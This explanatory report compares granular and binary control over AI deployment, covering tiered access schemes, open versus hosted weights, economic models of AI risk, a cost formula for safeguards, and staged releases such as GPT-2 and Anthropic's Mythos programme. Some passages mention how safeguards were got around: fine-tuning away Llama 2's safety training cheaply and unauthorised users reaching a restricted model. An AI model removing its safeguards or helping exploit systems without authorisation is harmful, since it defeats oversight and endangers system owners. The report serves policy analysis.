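# Granular versus binary control over AI deployment

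## What is the difference between granular and binary control of AI?

Companies and governments control the deployment of AI by deciding which systems people may use and on what terms. Binary control applies one decision to a whole system, as when a company releases or withholds a model, or a government allows or blocks a product. Granular control sets separate terms for separate abilities, users or settings. The choice between them matters most when the same ability is useful to both defenders and attackers.

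Someone might give an AI system a piece of software and ask it to find a security flaw, then write a short program that exploits the flaw to prove it is real. A hospital engineer who wants to repair the hospital's systems before anyone breaks in could make this request in exactly the same words as a thief who wants to break in.

Under a ban on the model, neither the hospital nor the thief gets an answer. The hospital loses a fast way to find its own weak points, and the thief has to use other tools. Under an unrestricted release, both get the answer, and the outcome depends on whether the hospital repairs the flaw before the thief exploits it. A granular rule sets conditions on who can get which kinds of help. For instance, anyone may get an explanation of the flaw and help repairing it, but only someone who has proved their identity and their authority over the software may get the working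 exploit.

OpenAI runs a scheme close to this one, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In one example, a user names a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit. The default version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. If OpenAI has vetted the user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but it still declines to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group under stronger verification, will do that. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate the design but don't show how often the vetting admits the wrong person.

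Binary control is a single yes-or-no decision about a whole AI system or class of systems, so an unrestricted release is as binary as a ban. Granular control is a set of separate permissions for what a system can do, for whom, where, or how independently. A gate is any check that determines whether a given request, user, domain or action is allowed.

### What a granular rule can vary

A rule can give users a more or less capable model depending on what they ask. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests for restricted subjects. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests about cybersecurity and most topics in biology and chemistry. Fable 5 answers all other requests at full strength, except suspected attempts to copy its abilities into a competitor's model.

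Granular control can also give different users different permissions on the same model. Anthropic offered the same underlying model under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity blocks lifted, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry blocks, but not the cybersecurity blocks, for selected biology researchers.

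Domain of use is the setting in which the output takes effect. Drafting a maintenance checklist takes much the same ability in a school workshop as in an aircraft hangar, but a mistake in the hangar does far more harm. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers of access. They would put any system offered for operational use in aviation, defence or critical infrastructure into the strictest tier, even if its general test scores would place it in a lower one.

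Autonomy is how far an AI may act without a person approving or supervising each step. Toh and Jain's scale runs from level 0, where the system only responds to prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start more AI agents or modify its own deployment. The hospital might let an AI write a repair at any hour of the night but require an engineer to approve it before installation.

Granular control also lets access change over time. Anthropic gave its first model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of defenders in April 2026, spent the following weeks working on the classifiers, and released Fable 5 to everyone in June. The public went from no access to partial access in about two months, without any change of principle.

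Real schemes combine several of these. OpenAI's varies the user and the capability together, and it also limits where the capability may take effect by distinguishing a test server from a live website.

### One model, many uses

Older software mostly did one job, so a regulator who banned a chess program stopped only chess-playing. A general-purpose model is trained on an enormous body of text, code and often images, and it can perform many tasks that nobody designed it for. In Anthropic's June announcement, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had reworked a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which Stripe estimated would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also reported that the same underlying model, as Mythos 5, designed proteins that gave strong drug candidates for nine of fourteen targets. Withholding that model to stop it from writing exploits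 would also have prevented the code migration and the protein designs.

Developers often cannot block harmful abilities while allowing useful ones, because the same ability can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Such abilities are called dual use. The exploit request is a plain example, and biology has subtler ones. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus carries gene therapies into the body, so better predictions could help patients, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The models beat specialised protein models at this task without being specifically trained for it.

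A gate based on subject matter alone blocks people with legitimate purposes, because the same capability can be dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers are broader than it would like and catch some harmless requests. Adding a gate on the user can restore access for researchers with a good reason to have it, but this requires checking who they are.

### Hosted access and open weights

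Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to anything a user types. Whoever holds that file controls which restrictions can be placed on the model's use.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can therefore screen or record each request, or close the account that sent it. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them. According to Toh and Jain, the developer can then no longer monitor how each copy is used, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model. Refusals built in by training are also fairly easy to remove. Lermen and colleagues, whose work Toh and Jain cite, undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200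 of computing.

Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, among the strongest open models of its day, needed at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, before the cost of servers. That expense keeps out casual users but does little to stop a well-funded group, and smaller models trained to imitate stronger ones can run on a personal computer. According to the paper, local copies also benefit organisations, which can keep sensitive data in house, stay on one version for as long as they like, and adapt the model freely. The privacy of local use helps protect hospital records, for example, but it also makes malicious users hard or impossible to monitor.

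Publishing a model's weights is close to a permanent binary decision, because the developer cannot take them back. Regulators keep some granular control. They can still require a licence from any bank or hospital that uses the model, because these institutions can be identified and penalised. But publication removes the ability to screen individual requests from people nobody can identify.

Toh and Jain complain that most debate about AI release treats hosted and open as the only options, although they acknowledge that researchers had been describing a gradient of options for years. They think this framing conflates the question of how capable a system may become with the question of who may obtain a given capability and on what terms.

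### Who can set a gate, and at what point

The earliest point of control is training, when a developer can decide not to build a system or a legislature can attach duties to building one. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The next point is release, where developers make most of the decisions and regulators occasionally overrule them. After release, control can apply to each request. For a hosted model, the developer has this control because it runs the servers.

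The last point of control is each action the AI takes, which matters once an AI can edit files or send commands to other machines as well as write text. Business customers have considerable control here. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer that checks any action needing elevated permissions before it runs. Customers can adapt the review policy to their own work and specify which systems the AI may touch. For example, a bank could allow scans of its test servers and forbid any action on the machines that hold accounts.

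Early gates require few decisions, but little information is available when those decisions are made. One order can stop a training run, but nobody knows exactly at that stage what the model would have been able to do. Decisions at a gate on actions can be based on the command and its target, but every one of an enormous number of actions must be judged correctly. Gates on requests fall somewhere between, and OpenAI acknowledges that its screening of cybersecurity requests can block legitimate defensive work.

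People also disagree about who should decide. Toh and Jain think developers who classify their own systems act quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. They would let independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide instead. This has some advantages, but such bodies would still depend on developers for much of their evidence.

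### Two early binary measures

The first prominent test in a Western democracy came in Italy. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the order limited OpenAI's processing of personal data in connection with ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI responded by suspending access throughout the country, so the privacy order worked in practice as a ban on ChatGPT.

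Other tools that ran on OpenAI's technology, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available throughout Italy's ban on ChatGPT, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured how the ban affected programmers by comparing the public activity of developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a halving of output, but their data don't support so strong a claim, because total activity showed no clear change, and neither did developers without a listed organisation. They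 also found that use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose, and they suspect that releases dipped largely because people spent time setting those tools up.

The block lasted about four weeks. In a notice of 12 April, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its data processing to users, name a proper legal basis for training on their data, let people object to that use, and put an age gate in front of the service. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* that the service returned on 28 April. The regulator had thus replaced a binary measure with narrower ones, including one that restricted access by users' age. The age gate was weak because it at first relied on whatever age people typed in.

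The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, which had passed to Ireland's regulator, and did not consider the privacy violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the 2023 block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people use. That seems right, since OpenAI acted within weeks when it risked losing a national market, while the fine led to no changes.

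The other measure had no legal force. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The signatories argued that not even the developers could understand or reliably predict such systems. If so, a rule with separate permissions for separate capabilities has a problem, since someone must first know what the capabilities are.

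*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) suggests the amount of computation in a training run as a possible dividing line for the pause. All training runs above the line would stop, regardless of who ran them or why. The institute was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or for the withdrawal of products already on the market.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but the laboratories carried on. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had lost the battle over the pause but had deepened public unease about the technology. A year after the letter, Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) accepted that there had been no pause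 and concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". The European Parliament had voted for the AI Act nine days before that anniversary, though it is hard to say how much the letter influenced the vote.

The two outcomes differed mostly because the Garante could cut off a market, while the institute could only make requests. They therefore don't show which kind of rule is better when someone can enforce it. That depends on how much of AI's benefit granular control preserves, how much harm still gets past its gates, how much the gates cost to run, and when a single yes-or-no decision works better.

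## When does finer control give more benefit for the same risk?

Economists started with a binary choice, in which society either uses advanced AI or stops. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) treats all of AI as a single machine. Each year the machine runs, it makes people richer but has some chance of killing everyone. The only decision is how long to run it.

### AI as a single switch

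Jones assumes that advanced AI would raise consumption per person by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Jones sets the yearly chance of extinction at 1% in one version and 2% in another, and calls both figures "completely made up". After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup>, where g is the growth rate, and humanity has survived with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>, where δ is the yearly risk. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors then stay at the new level of consumption forever.

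Another year of AI is worth having if the extra growth outweighs the expected loss of life. Jones compares the two by measuring the value of life in years of consumption. Economists typically value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. Jones shows that society should keep the AI running until the ratio reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

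How long this takes depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At a risk aversion of 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich someone already is. At 2 or above, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift. These are Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%:

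| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below six, so society should stop at once at every level of risk aversion in the table. With log utility, raising the yearly risk, which is an invented number, from 1% to 2% changes the answer from forty years of AI to none.

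Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either refuses AI or accepts it and faces all the extinction risk at once. At a risk aversion of 2, the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because of the ceiling on well-being. But if AI brought 10% growth and also halved the ordinary death rate, society should accept a risk of up to 29%, because longer lives don't run into that ceiling the way extra consumption does.

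So most of the risk that Jones's cautious society would tolerate is for the sake of medicine. With a single switch, it has to accept whatever makes AI dangerous to get the medical advances. Jones's equations give a rough idea of how valuable it would be to separate the two. In the simple version, growth and risk affect welfare only through their ratio, g/δ, so a control is worth having whenever it cuts risk by a larger proportion than it cuts growth. If a set of controls halved a 2% yearly risk and slowed growth from 10% to 8%, the ratio would rise from 5 to 8. A society with log utility, which would otherwise have refused AI, would then run it for 25 years, and one with a risk aversion of 2 would run it for about three.

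Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until such research has lowered the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under log utility. An online extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. After correcting a coding error in 2025, its author found that pausing was best for some parameter values.

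### Different start dates for different sectors

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model adoption as a separate choice for each sector rather than a single choice for the whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or move to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't go back to the old one. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

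Each sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that disaster arrives, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the damage and lost output that would follow. The estimated chance of disaster falls with each year that passes without one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%.

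The sectors with the least potential damage therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous ones adopt last. In the example, all sectors take about 40 years to adopt the new technology if it adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because damage grows with capability, so it does more harm if it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. These timings are not very reliable, since they rest on guesses such as damage of one to five times a sector's output.

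Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. Taxing every sector at the same rate can delay adoption but can't change the order. A separate tax for each sector could correct the order if the regulator knew the damage in each one.

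Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox," in which sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always beats leaving firms alone. The best sandbox also can't do worse than a temporary ban on everything, because such a ban is a sandbox with the damage limit set so low that no sector qualifies.

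### Learning from limited use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harm just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and objects that many harms appear only in real use. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless at first but change how people behave once it is widely used.

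If using AI is the only way to learn whether it is harmful, adopting it can be worthwhile even when the first period of use brings an expected loss. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. One period of use then loses 0.2 on average. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, so the regulator can withdraw it if it is, and society gains another 1 if it is not. If the second period counts at 90% of its value, the expected value of adoption is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.43. Adoption is worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 39%, compared with 25% if nobody could learn from use.

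The benefit of finer control depends on being able to withdraw the AI. Gans finds that when adoption is permanent, an initially optimistic regulator should go more slowly to learn before committing, while a moderately pessimistic one should allow a little use that it would otherwise have refused.

In Gans's model, when adoption is reversible, the best choice is full adoption or none, because the chance of discovering harm rises only in proportion to the number of users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that small tests can be disproportionately informative. Under one version of their formula, a test on a quarter of the population is half as likely to produce information as a full release. They conclude that a regulator should either permit release or require a test on a limited group, and after a test should decide whether to allow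 full release or withdraw the system. Taxes on harm don't work as well, because developers who underestimate the harm also underestimate the tax, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as a test of this kind.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a society that learns about a technology both by using it and as time passes. The regulator caps how far the technology may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows and however badly its interests diverge from society's. It is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. The cap is more flexible than a ban, but it doesn't distinguish between uses of the technology.

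Delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Most of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed. Under Gan's alternative, the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule, with all spare computing still going to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough to meet limits on both risk and delay. Customers lose all of the service's value in the first two years, and 13% of its value over five years. A regulator who enforced this plan would control how the laboratory uses its computers, which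 is finer control than deciding whether it may develop AI at all.

### A gate on one use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, no forbidden use slips through, no permitted sector is blocked by mistake, and enforcement takes no money or time. A real gate has a leak rate, false positives and overhead, and these three quantities determine whether it is worth having. The leak rate is the share of the harm behind the gate that gets through anyway. False positives are harmless requests or users that the gate blocks. Overhead is the money spent on vetting, monitoring and staff, plus the delay the gate causes.

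Suppose an AI model has three uses, with benefits and expected harms measured in the same units. Writing ordinary code and documents has a benefit of 60 and an expected harm of 1. Finding and repairing security flaws has a benefit of 30 and an expected harm of 5, since some people will look for flaws in systems they don't own. Writing working exploits has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 40.

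If the developer allows everything, the total benefit is 100 and the total harm is 46, for a net of 54. A ban on the whole model nets 0.

Suppose the developer blocks exploit writing and allows everything else. Coding and repair would bring a benefit of 90, but the gate wrongly blocks 5% of that work, which leaves 85.5. Coding and repair still cause harm of 6. The gate also lets through 10% of the harm from exploits, or 4, and costs 3 to run. The net benefit is 85.5 − 6 − 4 − 3, or 72.5. That is 18.5 more than allowing everything, even though the developer gives up all the benefit of legitimate exploit writing.

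The gate doesn't have to be very good to beat allowing everything. If only one figure changes, the gate remains better until the leak rate reaches about 56%, false positives reach about 26%, or the overhead reaches 21.5.

We can also compare policies by the harm they remove per unit of loss, counting both lost benefit and added overhead. The gate removes 36 units of harm. Its losses are 10 from lost exploit work, 4.5 from false positives and 3 from overhead, or 17.5 in total, so it removes about 2.1 units of harm per unit lost. The ban removes all 46 units of harm but loses all 100 units of benefit, a ratio of 0.46.

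The answer changes if exploits are much more dangerous. Raise their expected harm from 40 to 1,000, and a 10% leak lets through 100 instead of 4:

| Policy | Net if exploit harm is 40 | Net if exploit harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 54 | −906 |
| Gate exploits | 72.5 | −23.5 |
| Ban everything | 0 | 0 |

The ban is now the better choice unless the leak rate is below about 7.7%. The gate still removes far more harm per unit of net benefit given up, about 51 (900 for the same 17.5) against about 10 for the ban, but this ratio is misleading here because it ignores the harm that remains. For a regulator who already has the gate in place, moving to a full ban would remove another 106 of harm and give up another 82.5 of net benefit, so it is worth doing. When exploit harm was 40, the same step would have removed only 10 of harm for the same 82.5.

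### The general formula

Let B be the benefit of the uses that stay open and H their harm. Let b be the benefit of the gated use and D its harm. The false positive rate is f, the leak rate is L and the overhead is C. The three policies then net:

- Gate: (1 − f)B − H − LD − C
- Allow everything: B + b − H − D
- Ban everything: 0

The gate is better than allowing everything when the harm it stops exceeds the benefit it blocks plus its running cost ((1 − L)D > b + fB + C). It is better than a ban when the remaining benefit of the open uses, minus H and the running cost, exceeds the harm that still gets through ((1 − f)B − H − C > LD).

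In the example, even a gate that never leaks is worse than allowing everything if exploits do less than 17.5 of harm. Allowing everything remains the best alternative to the gate until exploit harm reaches 94. Beyond that, the ungated model does more harm than good, so the best alternative is a ban. The highest tolerable leak rate is then 76.5 divided by the exploit harm, so it halves each time the harm doubles.

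The formula can also help set how strict a gate should be. Blocking more requests usually lowers the leak rate but raises false positives. Each percentage point of false positives reduces net benefit by 0.9. When exploit harm is 40, each point of leakage reduces it by 0.4, so an extra point of false positives is worth accepting only if it cuts the leak rate by at least 2.25 points. When exploit harm is 1,000, a cut of 0.09 points is enough. Wrongly blocking many chemistry students could therefore be justified to prevent mass poisoning but not petty vandalism.

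So far the gate has shut out every exploit writer, including the hospital engineer who wants to test a repair. If vetting restored half of the legitimate exploit work, it would add 5 to the net. Vetting is worth doing if its running cost and the harm from any extra leaks total less than 5. When exploit harm is 40, a 12.5-point rise in the leak rate would be enough to cancel the gain, even if vetting cost nothing to run.

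### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that uses are separable, meaning a gate can block one and affect the others only through its false positive rate. The hospital engineer and the thief from the opening example type the same words, so a gate cannot distinguish them from the request alone. Developers may be able to make uses more separable during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a method that isolates dual-use capabilities so that different users can receive different versions of a model. The researchers tested it on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, among other subjects. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, about one-eightieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

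A second assumption is that the harms are known. Suppose nobody is sure whether exploits do 40 of harm or 1,000. Allowing everything becomes worse than a ban once the chance of the higher figure passes about 6%. With a 10% leak rate, the gate stays better than a ban until that chance passes about 75%. So uncertainty about a gated use is a fairly strong argument for keeping the gate. Uncertainty about the open uses is more worrying, because a gate doesn't restrict a dangerous use that nobody thought to put behind it. In the original example, an overlooked use with an expected harm above 72.5 would make the ban the better policy.

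Errors also have to be independent. If a developer puts exploits behind two gates that each leak 10%, only 1% gets through both when their failures are unrelated, but 10% gets through when the same attacks beat both. If exploit harm is 1,000, and the second gate adds its own overhead of 3 and wrongly blocks 5% of the remaining legitimate work, the pair yields a net benefit of about 59 with independent leaks and about −31 when the same attacks get past both. Independence is also doubtful across companies. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) notes that most leading systems descend from a small set of similar models, and therefore assumes that if one firm's AI is unsafe, its rival's is more likely to be unsafe too.

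The example also treats all 40 units of exploit harm as preventable by a gate or a ban, although some attackers would get the capability elsewhere. It should count only marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If half of the exploit harm would happen anyway, the gate prevents only 18 units of harm at a cost of 17.5 and is barely worth running.

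Whom a restriction hinders most also depends on who can get the capability elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models sophisticated attackers who find a substitute for a withheld model in about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. Under those assumptions, the chance of still having no substitute after one year is about 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so an open release would help the defenders more than these attackers. Casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain the most. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some plausible-looking set of numbers. Commey advises measuring how well safeguards deter misuse separately from how much they obstruct legitimate work, which are in effect the leak rate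 and the false positive rate.

Finally, the formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, while the company running the gate counts mainly its own. Competition can make this mismatch worse. Choi and colleagues find that the advantage of being first can push rival firms to deploy too early, although a firm may also wait too long to learn from a rival's mistakes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Suppose a developer in the original example captured all the benefit but bore all the overhead and a tenth of the harm. It would net 95.4 by allowing everything and 81.5 with the gate, so it would leave exploits open. The gate would be more profitable only if the developer bore at least about half of the harm.

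## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. Suppose an unnoticed flaw in the model harms one user in every 1,000. If a million people get the model at once, the flaw harms about 1,000 of them. If 1,000 people get it first, the flaw harms one of them on average, and there is a 63% chance that it shows up at least once. If it does, the developer can fix it before the other 999,000 people get the model.

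Staging also gives everyone else time to prepare. Schools can decide how to handle machine-written essays, for example, and software companies can fix flaws that a new model would help criminals find.

A small first stage can easily miss rare problems. If a flaw harms one user in 100,000, a stage of 1,000 users has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A developer that picks only trustworthy users also learns little about what criminals would do with the system. Staging also depends on someone examining the evidence before each expansion and having the power to stop the expansion. A company that has committed to a launch date may collect plenty of evidence and never act on it.

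### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the method well known with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore published four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The versions with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, generally wrote more convincing text.

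| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no significant steps towards it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed most of the interest to press coverage of the February announcement. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, so the monitoring was weakest for the most capable attackers.

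Four outside institutions studied the model under legal agreements or through a secure interface. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful evidence for the last decision because it suggested that the largest model would add relatively little risk.

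Other results were more worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writing from several extremist ideologies and found that it learned to imitate each one fairly quickly. OpenAI's simplest detector of machine-written text was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest version, though people could make detection harder by training the model further or changing how it chose words.

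Some researchers thought that withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 was a mistake. Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built GROVER, a similar model for writing fake news, and found that its largest version could spot GROVER's own output with 92% accuracy, so they argued that publishing large models would help defenders. OpenAI agreed that it would, but replied that publication also enabled misuse and that the detectors could be fooled. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers.

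OpenAI conceded that motivated people could reproduce GPT-2 whatever the company did. The nine-month staged release produced a good deal of research, but it doesn't show that staging prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also never had to refuse to go ahead with a stage, so nobody found out whether it would have.

### The gradient of release and structured access

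Each of OpenAI's stages was irreversible because the company published the weights. Irene Solaiman, first author on the GPT-2 report, later placed staged release within a wider range of options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In Commey's summary, these run from staged access through hosted services and downloadable weights to fully open systems. A developer can choose a point on this range to suit the system and move along it as evidence comes in.

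Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, but noted that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The first stage for the image generator Stable Diffusion lasted only 12 days in 2022. Its developer, Stability AI, was letting people use a hosted version and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them, so the company could no longer decide whether the next stage should go ahead.

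Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access covers releases in which the developer hosts the model and mediates every use, so the developer can narrow access again if a stage goes badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release to limited groups and controlled online access among the ways a developer can reduce risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined staging with structured access in April 2026. It announced that it would give selected organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, through Project Glasswing, instead of making the model generally available. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and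 web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to try new ones first on a less capable model, where a failure would matter less.

Independent tests supported the concern. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed every step, although nobody was defending the network.

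The launch announcement named twelve partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the addition in June of about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. In October Anthropic moved the members into a permanent programme for vetted security professionals.

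Access restrictions failed almost immediately in at least one case. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group got into the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details that hackers had stolen from another company. They reportedly kept using it for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond a supplier's systems.

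David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. Solaiman and colleagues had warned of the same trade-off in 2019, since every extra partner makes a leak more likely. But the reports describe people using a hosted model, not copying its weights. Anthropic could still cut off their access, whereas Stability AI could not take back Stable Diffusion.

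### Why a head start could help defenders

Software companies already use a similar method for individual flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker, then waits about 90 days before publishing the details so that the company can prepare a patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) argues that AI undermines this arrangement because attackers with a good model can find the same flaw themselves. An AI developer can restore the delay by giving the model to defenders first.

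In their model, a defender and an attacker race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit before attacking. Each side can attempt one step per round, and better AI makes finding, writing and testing more likely to succeed.

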